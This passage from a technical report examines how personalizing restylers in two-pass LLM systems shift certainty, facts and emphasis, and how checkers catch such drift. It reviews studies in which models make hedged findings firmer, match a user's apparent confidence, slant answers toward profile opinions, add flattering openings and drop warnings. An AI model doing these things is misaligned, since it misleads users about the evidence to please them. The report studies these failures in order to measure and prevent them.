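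In another example, the source concluded that 12 weeks of supplements and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat and blood lipids in elderly women with type 2 diabetes and a vitamin D deficiency. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the regimen "significantly reduced" abdominal fat. This wording is firmer, but it also adds a claim of significance, which is fact drift. Some of the changes that the judge counted as distorted certainty therefore also changed the facts.

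### Larger models, temperature and whole documents

Larger models did not solve the problem. On news rewriting, the Claude models improved with size, from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a rate of 69.5%, slightly better than the older Flash-Lite. The GPT-5.4 models did not improve steadily with size, with 44.3% for nano, 39.5% for mini and 46.1% for the full model. On paraphrased X-ray sentences, the eight models ranged from 11.1% to 29.1%, and size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, which may have lowered its own rate, but the older classifier gave it the lowest rate too.

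Whether rewriting more often made texts firmer or weaker depended on the model and the kind of text. In news rewriting, GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of the texts firmer and, by subtraction, about 31% weaker, while Opus 4.7 made 31.7% firmer and 24% weaker. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 instead made 16.2% firmer and about 3% weaker. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by adding the same amount of caution to every restyled answer.

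A low temperature setting may preserve facts but make hedged claims sound more certain. Belem and colleagues normally used a temperature of 1. When they set it to 0, so that the models always picked the most probable next word, distortion rose by 9 to 20% across the models, mostly through added certainty. Yet low temperatures helped to preserve facts and conditions in the tests by Mohamed and colleagues and by Peters and Chin-Yee. The added certainty may arise because the most probable way to word a finding is often the unhedged one. No test has measured both effects on the same texts, so a developer would have to check facts and certainty separately at each setting.

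Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, using 500 scientific abstracts and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge listed the claims that the two versions shared, then compared the certainty of each. Models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, they changed only 2 to 5% of the sentences. Belem and colleagues haven't validated this version of the judge against human ratings, and they call the results initial evidence.

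These rates are per claim. At a rate of 20%, an answer with four claims would have a 59% chance of containing at least one change, if the changes were independent.

Published research may show the same tendency. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became common, reports that the use of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is consistent with authors using models to polish their prose, but it doesn't prove that the models removed the hedges, and the collection covers only one field.

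### Certainty over repeated rewrites

Repeated rewriting loses facts, and it can also add certainty. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. On scientific findings, most of the change in certainty happened in the first rewrite, but on X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences firmer after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share of sentences made firmer grew by 13 to 20 percentage points over the five rewrites, while the share made less certain stayed below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

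Expressed confidence often rises in small steps. In one chain, effusions that "could be" there became effusions that "may be present", then effusions that "are present". Each step can pass as a paraphrase, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one could accept every step.

Belem and colleagues think models have more hedging to erode in X-ray sentences, which contain 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. They point out that the two sets of texts also differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, carefully hedged answers, including many about health, are most at risk when restyled. Writing every new version from the neutral answer also prevents this accumulation.

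### Asking the model to preserve certainty

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to change the certainty. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings by adding three instructions to the prompt one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original degree of certainty. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Task and prompt | Rewrites with changed certainty | Rewrites that became firmer |
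|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, original prompt | 50.6% | 26.7% |
| Paraphrase, all three instructions | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| News, original prompt | 64.3% | 39.7% |
| News, all three instructions | 41.9% | about half of the changes or fewer |

The instructions to preserve meaning and not to hallucinate made changes in expressed certainty less common, but increases still outnumbered decreases. Adding the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equally common. In the paraphrases, the share that became more certain fell by about seven percentage points, while the share that became less certain fell by about three.

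That balance is less useful than it sounds because each user reads only one answer, and an underconfident claim in somebody else's answer doesn't correct an overconfident claim about vitamin D in theirs. Around 40% of the rewrites still differed from their sources. Christian and Mazor's instructions to ignore race and gender had the same shortcoming.

Belem and colleagues also suggest putting worked examples in the prompt, generating several versions and rejecting those that change the certainty, or training models with a penalty for such changes. They haven't tested any of these.

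A more specific instruction might also help. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a model an answer and a list of hedging expressions, each with an estimate of how confident it sounds to readers. The model then rewrites the answer to correct its confidence without changing its meaning. A two-pass system could adapt this method to preserve confidence by listing the hedges in the neutral answer and requiring the restyler to use expressions of equal strength. To sound casual, the restyler could then replace "may" with "might", but not with "does".

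### Why models add certainty

Belem and colleagues could rule out some explanations and only narrow down others.

**Random word choice.** This isn't the cause, because distortion increased when the models always took the most probable word.

Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Hedges take up space, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But several models also raised the certainty in about 45 to 55% of news rewrites whose length was within one word of the source.

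**The model's own beliefs.** Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful relation between a model's opinion of a claim and the change in the claim's certainty (the correlation was about −0.1). This suggests that the restyler in a two-pass system won't necessarily keep a hedge, even if it would doubt the claim when asked.

Models may learn how each genre expresses doubt and apply those habits whatever the source says. Science journalists often drop hedges, while radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt. This would fit the high rates for news and the lower rates for X-ray reports, but journalistic habits can't explain why models also add certainty when they merely paraphrase.

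Earlier studies found that models trained on human ratings favour confident wording, and that raters give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. The studies tested question answering, so they don't establish that this training changes how models rewrite text.

If genre is part of the cause, a user's preference for casual prose could make the restyled answer sound more certain. People may hedge less in casual chat than in medical reviews, and a restyler that imitates casual chat would then hedge less too. Researchers could test this by comparing the certainty of formal and casual versions of the same neutral answer.

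### When the restyler knows what the user believes

The models that Belem and colleagues tested had no information about a user, so the results show how rewriting alone affects expressed certainty. The rates don't transfer directly to an assistant, because scientists and radiologists wrote the source sentences, whereas a restyler works on a model's prose, which may hedge differently. The sentences also lacked the surrounding text, which might have helped a model judge how cautious to be. And the newest models in the study are older than some of the restylers that Wen and colleagues tested, such as GPT-6 Astra.

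A profile adds another risk, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls certainty matching, where a model expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants so as to match the user's apparent certainty. No one seems to have published a test of whether a restyler that is given the user's opinion shifts the certainty of the text towards it. PERPL didn't test this, because its reader profiles contained no opinions about the claims.

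*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test. It used forum posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a comment saying that they were. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, was given both and rewrote the comment to be more receptive, meaning that it showed an understanding of the person's side. The rewrites kept the verdict 97.9% of the time, so a rewriter can read the user's own account and still tell them that they were wrong.

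But this result covers only the verdict. The LLM judge that checked the rewrites was told to accept a softened verdict as the same verdict and to ignore differences in hedging. The rewriting prompt also asked for hedging, among other techniques. Many of the rewrites therefore probably expressed the unwelcome verdict less firmly, as the user would prefer, and the check could not record this.

#### Evidence from answers written in one pass

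There is good evidence that when a model answers in one pass, its expressed confidence shifts toward the user's. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) generated about 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, written to imply different degrees of belief without offering new evidence. LLM judges then estimated how much credence each prompt and each answer expressed. The paper defines credence as the price the speaker would consider fair for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true.

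The Pander Score is the slope of the answer's credence against the user's, with both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the answer's credence doesn't depend on the user's, and a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far as the user's. The table gives the scores for prompts that discuss a claim and for prompts that assign a task based on it, such as writing a sign or a report.

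| Model | Discussing the claim | Carrying out a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model's answer expresses 50% credence when the user seems undecided. If the user instead seems 90% sure, a score of 16 means the answer moves to about 59%, and a score of 65 means it moves to about 81%. Botas and colleagues found that all 18 models they studied scored higher on tasks than in discussion. They kept only the task prompts in which accuracy clearly mattered.

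Restyling is a task, so the second column is probably the better guide. However, a model given only the user's claim has nothing to contradict it, while a restyler has a neutral answer to stick to. The task scores also depend on the judge, as one of the two judges gave scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. The task scores show that certainty matching is a real risk for a restyler, but not how large the risk would be.

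How certain or anxious the user seems in the profile might also matter. *SWAY* (2026), another study of sycophancy, reviews experiments in which phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I think" in a prompt changed the model's output. A profile note saying the user is "convinced" that vitamin D works could therefore have more effect than one saying the user "thinks" so. Earlier work summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* found that models are less likely to explain probabilities to users who sound anxious, so a restyler could also drop uncertainty to reassure an anxious user.

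#### How to test a restyler for certainty matching

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could keep the neutral answer fixed, change only the opinion in the profile, and fit the line that Botas and colleagues use:

logit c(Y) = α + β · logit v(P)

Here *c(Y)* is the credence that the restyled answer expresses in the claim, *v(P)* is the credence that the profile attributes to the user, and logit is the log-odds. If β is zero, the user's opinion has no effect on the certainty of the answer, and if β is positive, the restyler is matching that certainty to the user's opinion.

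*BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, suggests a useful control. It compares how a model's stated belief shifts when the prompt attributes an opinion to the user and when it attributes the same opinion to a third party. Testing the restyler with both versions would show whether it is deferring to the user or reacting to the opinion regardless of whose it is.

Withholding the user's opinions from the restyler guarantees that β is zero, so a developer can do this without waiting for the results. It removes certainty matching but not the distortion that Belem and colleagues found, which occurs even without a profile.

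### Measuring "small but real"

In the vitamin D example, the neutral answer says that the trials do not establish that vitamin D prevents infections, while the restyled answer says that "the effect is small but real". A judge comparing how strongly each text supports the claim that vitamin D prevents respiratory infections should rate the restyled answer clearly firmer, which is +2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The certainty of the other three claims hasn't changed. The "6% fewer colds" figure is wrong, but it is stated as flatly as the neutral answer's 6% lower odds. One claim in four has therefore changed in certainty, so the distortion rate is 25%, all of it upward.

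The judge might not reach this result with its standard question, which asks which text presents its main finding more confidently. The neutral answer's main finding, that the trials are inconclusive, is stated without any hedge, so a judge that takes the question literally could rate both sentences as equally firm and record no change. The version for whole documents has a different weakness in that it leaves out content with no counterpart in the source. If the judge treats "small but real" as a new claim, the distortion rate becomes 0 out of 3.

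Belem and colleagues validated their judge only on pairs of texts that express the same underlying claim, and this pair barely qualifies. The solution is to name the claim in the judge's prompt and ask how strongly each text supports it. The fair-bet question from Botas and colleagues would do this and also measure the size of the change. If readers would pay 60 cents for a bet that vitamin D prevents infections after reading the neutral answer, and 95 cents after reading the restyled one, then δ is 0.35. These prices are invented, but a developer could collect real ones from an LLM judge and set a limit on how much restyling may change them.

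## Changes to the emphasis

A restyler can change an answer's emphasis without writing anything false or overconfident, for example by giving three sentences to the claim the user hopes for and half a line to the one they would rather not read.

Emphasis is harder to control than facts or confidence because changing it is part of the restyler's job. Nobody needs a restyler to alter a dose or delete a "may", so a developer can treat every such change as a mistake. But users want short answers, the main point first and examples they recognise, and all of these affect how much space claims get and where they appear. For example, Wen and colleagues' rules for PERPL let a rewrite change its emphasis as long as it keeps the necessary qualifications.

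### When a change of emphasis counts as drift

One way to test for drift is to imagine the same user reading both the neutral and the restyled answer. A change in emphasis is drift if the restyled answer would lead them to a different conclusion, or make them miss a warning they would have noticed in the neutral one.

The test has to assume that the user understood the neutral answer. Someone who misreads a technical text and then understands the plain version will also change their conclusion, but in that case the restyling has worked as intended. "Conclusion" should include what the user would do next. If a runner finishes both versions thinking that vitamin D probably does little, but buys a large supply after reading only one of them, the restyling has changed the emphasis.

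Under this test, bullet points, simpler words and a summary at the top are usually harmless. Examples from the user's own life are harder to judge. Suppose the restyler writes "Think of a runner training outdoors all through January" and then gives the trial result word for word. The example implies that the result applies to runners in particular. But the trials pooled many kinds of people, and the result for adults aged 16 to 64 was even less conclusive. An example that only explains a term is safer. Betting on a race would help a runner understand what odds are without implying anything about who benefits from vitamin D.

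A friendly opening can read as agreement. "Good call looking into vitamin D for your customers!" praises a plan, and a seller may then treat the inconclusive trial results below it as a technicality. "Good thing to ask before winter training!" is fine because it praises only the question. A developer can test an opening by deleting it and asking whether the reader's conclusion would change. If the restyled answer acknowledges the user's view, it should do so in the same sentence as the disagreement, as in "I can see why you'd stock it, but the trials don't show that it prevents infections."

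When a user asks for a very short answer, the restyler has to cut claims. A strict count records these cuts as fact drift even though the user asked for them. In that case, the test prioritizes the conclusion, then any warning that could change what the user does, then everything else.

### A simple measure, as an illustration

Imagining a reader for each answer is impractical when there are thousands, so a developer needs a numerical measure to find the suspicious ones. The measure below is an illustration, and nobody has validated it.

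Match each claim in the neutral answer with its counterpart in the restyled one, and count the words spent on each. Let w_i be claim *i*'s share of the words before restyling and w'_i its share afterwards. The shift in emphasis is

D = ½ Σ |w_i − w'_i|

If the shares of four claims change from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the differences are 0, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They add up to 0.30, and half of that is 0.15, so 15% of the space has moved from some claims to others. The formula halves the sum because every move appears in it twice, once where a claim loses space and once where another gains it. Cutting every claim by the same proportion gives a D of 0, so the measure doesn't penalise brevity.

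The table applies it to the two vitamin D texts. The count leaves out the seven-word greeting, which makes no claim, and pairs "so the effect is small but real" with the statement that the trials are inconclusive, even though the two conflict.

| Claim | Words in the neutral answer | Words in the restyled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 25 (0.36) | 12 (0.24) |
| Trials don't establish an effect | 20 (0.29) | 7 (0.14) |
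| Dose warning | 9 (0.13) | 6 (0.12) |
| Other reasons to take it | 16 (0.23) | 25 (0.50) |

D is 0.27, and all of the space that moved went to the only claim that favours taking the supplement. Half of the restyled answer is now about other reasons to take vitamin D, mostly because the restyler mentioned the customers and explained the point about bones in more detail.

However, D barely reflects the change to the dose warning, because the warning moved later in the answer but its share hardly changed. In the neutral answer 64% of the words come before the warning, compared with 88% in the restyled answer. Position needs its own figure, since a restyler could reverse the order of all the claims and still get a D of 0. Neither figure accounts for the brackets.

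A separate check should also confirm that each warning survives. If the restyler had copied the neutral answer exactly except for deleting the dose warning, D would be 0.13, about half the score of the text that kept the warning. A lost warning should count as a failure whatever the other numbers are.

D also raises false alarms. For a user with a vitamin D deficiency, an answer that spends half its words on deficiency could be very good and would still score 0.27. The measure can pick out answers for a closer look, but it can't show whether the change was justified.

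*Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026) reviews alternatives from research on other kinds of text. To measure which statements in a text are most prominent, researchers have asked people directly, tested what people remember after the text is taken away, and checked which statements turn up in several independent summaries. The summary method would be easy to adapt. A developer could have a model summarise each version in one sentence, twenty times, and count how often each claim appears. If the inconclusive trials appeared in 18 summaries of the neutral answer and 3 of the restyled one, the emphasis would have changed, whatever the word counts. This method would probably detect the effect of the brackets too.

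Another option is to classify the overall framing. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) labels texts as positive, neutral or negative and counts how often a model's summary has a different label from its source. For most models, the label changed in 14.5 to 16% of summaries of interviews and product reviews. For Phi-3-mini, a small model, it changed in 34.5%. Like the rates for Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, these don't carry over directly to restyling, but the method does. It would probably label the neutral vitamin D answer neutral and the restyled one positive.

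### Edits that change the emphasis without a profile

Models also shift the emphasis when they have no information about the reader. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion and expansion.

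They then converted every draft and revision into an embedding and measured how far each essay had moved. The students' own revisions moved the essays a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, all in a similar direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. The shifts were largest for completion and expansion, but still large when the models were asked only to make minimal edits or correct the grammar.

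An embedding reflects wording as well as meaning, so these distances probably overstate how much the arguments changed. Even in minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, which could shift an essay's embedding somewhat without changing its argument. The published examples are better evidence that meaning changed, although they don't show how often. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, dropped "perhaps", and weakened the conclusion to America not being ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

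Another example is closer to pure emphasis drift. A student's opening paragraph gave 45 words to the arguments for self-driving cars and 48 to the arguments against, then concluded in their favour. GPT-5 mini's general revision reached the same conclusion but gave 32 words to the arguments in favour and 12 to the objections, which it reduced to a single clause about the technology being imperfect and needing development and regulation. The objections' share of the words spent on arguments fell from 52% to 27%, and a reader would no longer learn what the critics worry about.

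Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial with 100 people, who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot, and 27 of these relied on it heavily. Among the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without the chatbot. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays in the group without the chatbot had been neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' would have been.

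The trial randomised access to the chatbot but not how much people used it. People with weak opinions may have relied on it more, so heavy use didn't necessarily cause the neutrality. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

The two experiments were about editing and co-writing, and neither involved a user profile or a neutral answer to restyle. But editing is basically the same operation as restyling, and these edits pulled the text towards the model's own preferences.

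### What a profile does to the emphasis

A profile can shift an answer's emphasis towards the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that received a profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. The study tested one-pass personalization, so it shows what a restyler might do but not how often it would do it.

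They sorted the answers that brought in irrelevant personal details into recurring types:

- **Profile details as decoration.** A retired police officer asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly, then compared it with crime statistics in view of his career.
- **Advice inflation.** An intern with little money asked what the time value of money is. Claude Sonnet turned the definition into a guide to saving part of his pay.
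- **Unsolicited care.** A student and new parent asked what a balance sheet shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it, then added a note about her anxiety and lost sleep and suggested counselling.

The comparison for the police officer passes the test for drift, because he would still learn what GDP is. The intern's answer is more doubtful, since a reader could remember the savings plan and not the concept. The student's explanation of the balance sheet is intact, but she might well find the added note intrusive. In a two-pass system, comparing the claims in the first answer with those in the restyled one would catch both pieces of unrequested advice.

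It would be less likely to catch what Wang and colleagues call implicit evaluative skew. A professor whose profile recorded a low opinion of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's ideas asked how influential Feyerabend had been. Gemini 2.5 Pro called his influence significant but indirect, and described him as a provocateur rather than a system builder. Each statement is defensible, but the choice of statements and adjectives slants the answer. When the researchers reversed users' stated preferences in tests of this kind, 94.8% of the answers flipped towards the opposite view. The experiment suggested above for certainty matching, which varies only the opinion in the profile, could also test a restyler for this skew.

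Profiles also narrowed the advice. For open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues had a model list the options that would be useful to each user, then counted how many appeared in the answer. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of these options without the user's profile and 34.2% with it. On a question about extra income, models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks. They left out consulting for users in poor health.

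Asking the models to reflect first on whether they needed the personal details reduced the use of irrelevant details but did little to reverse the narrowing of options. With both profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, but its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% without personal information. A restyler would have to delete options already in the neutral answer to narrow it. That should make narrowing rarer and easier to detect, but no one seems to have tested this.

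#### Facts that experts and teenagers don't get

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) measured omission across 12 invented users who asked six models about giving up smoking. A program searched each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms, nicotine replacement and prescription drugs. In five of the six models, self-described experts got fewer kinds of fact than novices. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, experts got an average of 2.74 kinds and novices got 4.17.

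One of the experts was a lung specialist who smoked in secret. Claude Sonnet's answer to him covered two of the seven kinds of fact and emphasized the shame that healthcare workers feel about smoking. A lung specialist certainly knows that drugs for quitting smoking exist, but Yousefi and colleagues point out that he may never have looked into taking one himself. A restyler should therefore shorten the explanation of a treatment for an expert but still name the treatment.

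GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Part of that gap is correct, because US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. The right content depends on the user's age here, so the model should have the age in the first pass.

Yousefi and colleagues then added a prompt that listed the facts every user should get and left tone, vocabulary and framing free. This narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 43 percentage points on average, and Claude Sonnet's coverage on questions that didn't concern pregnancy rose from 3.71 to 5.08. The prompt partly backfired with Grok 4.3, whose answers shrank from 622 words to 296 and mentioned health risks less often (63%, down from 83%), even though the prompt required them. A two-pass system doesn't need a handwritten list for each subject, because it can use the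 claims in the neutral answer instead.

The invented users differed in several ways at once, including job and smoking history, so the study can't show that age or expertise alone caused the gaps. The effect may also depend on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements of identity with names and conversation histories, and some differences between groups reversed when the cue changed. A stored profile could therefore shift the emphasis differently from a statement like "I'm a 40-year-old pulmonologist".

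### What readers conclude

Every measure so far examines the text, but the test for drift is about the reader. Users' opinions of an answer are as poor a guide to emphasis as to fidelity. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average share of useful options fell from 81.3% to 39.6% when models received both profile and memories, while annotators' ratings of usefulness fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 out of 5. People can't easily tell that an option is missing if they never saw it. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) cites earlier experiments on recommendations in which personalised explanations satisfied users more but made their decisions less effective.

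Comprehension tests are better. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training each read six summaries of health research. Experts wrote three of them. For the other three, the participant first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and a model then wrote a summary suited to those questions. Participants understood the personalised summaries better and rated them more highly. The study also found that personalisation can increase invented content and reinforce readers' existing biases.

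The gain in comprehension may not come from the summaries themselves. Participants had discussed the research with a chatbot before reading the personalised version, and everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could also have helped. The medical annotators chose questions about each study's motivation and results, so a high score doesn't show that a reader noticed a warning.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* isolates emphasis more cleanly. Its explanations contain the same sentences, and only their order is fitted to the user's history. It measures objective comprehension and compares this order with others, including one fitted to a different user. A study of restyling could likewise keep the neutral answer's sentences and vary only their order or length. It could also measure what people intend to do, as *First Impressions* (2026) does by recording purchase intent as participants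 read AI summaries and customer reviews.

A developer could test the vitamin D answer by randomly showing supplement sellers either the neutral or the restyled text. After taking the text away, the developer would ask whether they would tell a customer that vitamin D prevents colds, and whether the answer mentioned any risks. If the two groups reply differently, the restyling has changed what readers conclude or notice. The developer could attribute the difference to emphasis only if both texts gave the same facts with the same confidence.

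## Checking the restyled answer before the user sees it

A two-pass system can check every restyled answer while the user waits. The loop works like this:

1. The restyler writes the restyled answer.
2. A checker, usually a language model, compares it with the neutral answer.
3. If the checker finds no drift, the user gets the restyled answer.
4. If it finds drift, the system either sends the answer back to the restyler with the complaint or uses the fallback and shows the neutral answer.

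If the checker wrongly rejects a restyled answer, the user loses only the personal style, but if it misses a change in meaning, the user can end up with a wrong answer. That is a reason to prefer a strict checker, up to a point.

### Two published versions

Identity-Robust Generation, the system by Zhang and colleagues, instructs the restyler to change only the presentation, then checks whether the restyled answer keeps the meaning of the neutral one. If the check finds any discrepancy, the system uses the fallback without retrying. The user still gets the formatting they asked for in the question, such as bullet points, because the earlier stages don't remove such requests. The paper includes its restyling prompts but not its verification prompt, so readers can't tell whether a lost caveat or a more confident verb would count as a discrepancy.

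Wen and colleagues use an auditor to compare fact-checking explanations with the evidence. The auditor passes an explanation, fails it for a defect that the writing model can repair, or requests a source review when essential evidence is missing or conflicting. When it fails an explanation, it quotes the faulty words and suggests a repair. The writing model then makes the smallest sufficient correction, and the auditor checks the result again, for up to two rounds. They use this loop only to build training data. The finished rewriter, PERPL, writes its explanations with no check afterwards.

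*PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether LLM judges recognise appropriate use of personal information, builds its test items with a similar loop of up to three attempts. It applies fixed rules before the model call, for example to reject a response that asks for clarification or goes off topic. A restyling system could similarly save money by having a program compare the numbers in the original and restyled answers before calling a model.

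Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report how often their check flagged an answer. Wen and colleagues kept 2,080 fact-checks, but they don't say how many they started with or how many explanations needed revision. A developer therefore can't learn from either paper how many users would lose their personalization.

### How many drifted answers get through

Suppose that 10 of every 100 restyled answers have drifted, and that the checker catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. It rejects 8 drifted answers and 4.5 of the 90 sound ones, so 12.5 users get the neutral answer. Of the 87.5 restyled answers that users see, 2 have drifted, or 2.3%. In general,

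F = d·c + (1 − d)·r

M = d(1 − c) / (1 − F)

where *d* is the share of restyled answers that have drifted, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, *r* the share of sound answers it wrongly rejects, *F* the share of users who get the fallback, and *M* the share of drifted answers among the restyled ones shown.

How useful the same checker is depends heavily on the restyler. Wen and colleagues' fidelity results aren't exactly drift rates, but they give a realistic range for *d*. The table keeps *c* at 80% and *r* at 5%.

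| Restyler | Drifted, per 100 | Users who get the fallback | Sound answers among the rejected | Drifted, among restyled answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.2% |
| The example above | 10 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 2.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 26.0 | 24.5 | 3.7 | 6.9% |

With the best restyler, the check rejects almost seven sound answers for each drifted one it stops, and the users who would have seen those sound answers lose personalization. With the weakest restyler, nearly every answer the check rejects has drifted, but a quarter of users get no personalization and about one in fifteen of the answers shown has still drifted. Replacing the restyler would help those users more than tuning the checker.

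A retry gives some users a personalized answer instead of the fallback. If second attempts drift as often as first ones, a retry cuts the number of users in the example who get the fallback from 12.5 to 1.6, and the share of drifted answers among the restyled ones shown stays at 2.3%. But an answer that fails once is probably hard to restyle faithfully. If half of the second attempts drift, 5.3 users get the fallback. The share of drifted answers rises to 3.4%, because each attempt is another chance for a mistake to get past the checker. The checker's complaint should make second attempts better than first ones, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

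### Omissions are the hardest to catch

A checker can examine the words of an added or altered claim, but an omission leaves no words to examine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects LLM judges. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a verified note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies the error was the removal of a fact established in the consultation, and in 202 it was an addition or alteration. They then measured how often a judge that reads the transcript scores the flawed note below the verified one, where 0.5 is chance.

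Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Neither asking eight times, nor switching from a yes/no verdict to a score, nor letting an optimiser rewrite the prompt produced a usable detector. One judge already in commercial use had a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%.

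Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one appears in the note worked better. Fox and colleagues did this both with a pipeline that extracts the facts before it receives the note and with a single long prompt that covers both steps. The table applies their results to 100 answers, 10 of which have lost something important.

| Check | Catches | Wrongly rejects | Users who get the fallback | Drifted, among restyled answers shown |
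|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question about the whole note, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 33.1 | 8.6% |
| List and check the facts in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 9.3 | 7.0% |
| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | 4.9 | 7.9% |

The assumed 80% looks very optimistic beside these figures. The single call is the stricter of the two fact-listing methods. It stops 1.2 more drifted answers than the pipeline, but it also leaves 4.4 more users without personalization, about three of whom had sound answers.

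Restyled answers should be easier to check than clinical notes. A note can properly leave out much of a consultation, so the judge has to decide what matters, whereas a restyler should normally keep every claim in a short neutral answer. But models can miss omissions even when they have both texts. Fox and colleagues cite *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 test that gave models an original and an edited document. The models found insertions with F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 86% or more, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average for deletions. Human reviewers may not have this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

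Omissions were hardest to detect when a trace of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note, and both fact-listing methods failed when the note fully restated the fact elsewhere. Checkers may therefore miss softened warnings, where the restyler cuts the main statement and leaves a passing mention. The thresholds also did not transfer from the benchmark to notes from real products, so developers have to calibrate a checker on their own restyled answers.

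*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) detects omissions without a judge. It replaces one fact in the source with an alternative of the same type, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model changes. The probability should change if the summary conveys the fact and stay about the same if the fact is missing. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case with an omission above one without. The best method that used only the text scored 0.640. But after an adjustment for paraphrases that keep the meaning, the score of *COVERAGE-TRACE* fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a two-pass system, because a restyler paraphrases nearly everything.

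If the user has asked for a very short answer, the checker must also identify which claims matter most. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to do this using hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. On 25 admissions, the detector flagged an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. It took 18 to 20 seconds per summary, which is too long for a chat, although a hospital record is far longer than a neutral answer.

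### A checker with the restyler's blind spots

If the restyler treats "6% lower odds" as meaning "6% fewer colds", a checker built on the same model may well make the same mistake. Wen and colleagues used OpenAI models of the same generation as writer and auditor, so both could have learned the same mistakes from their training data.

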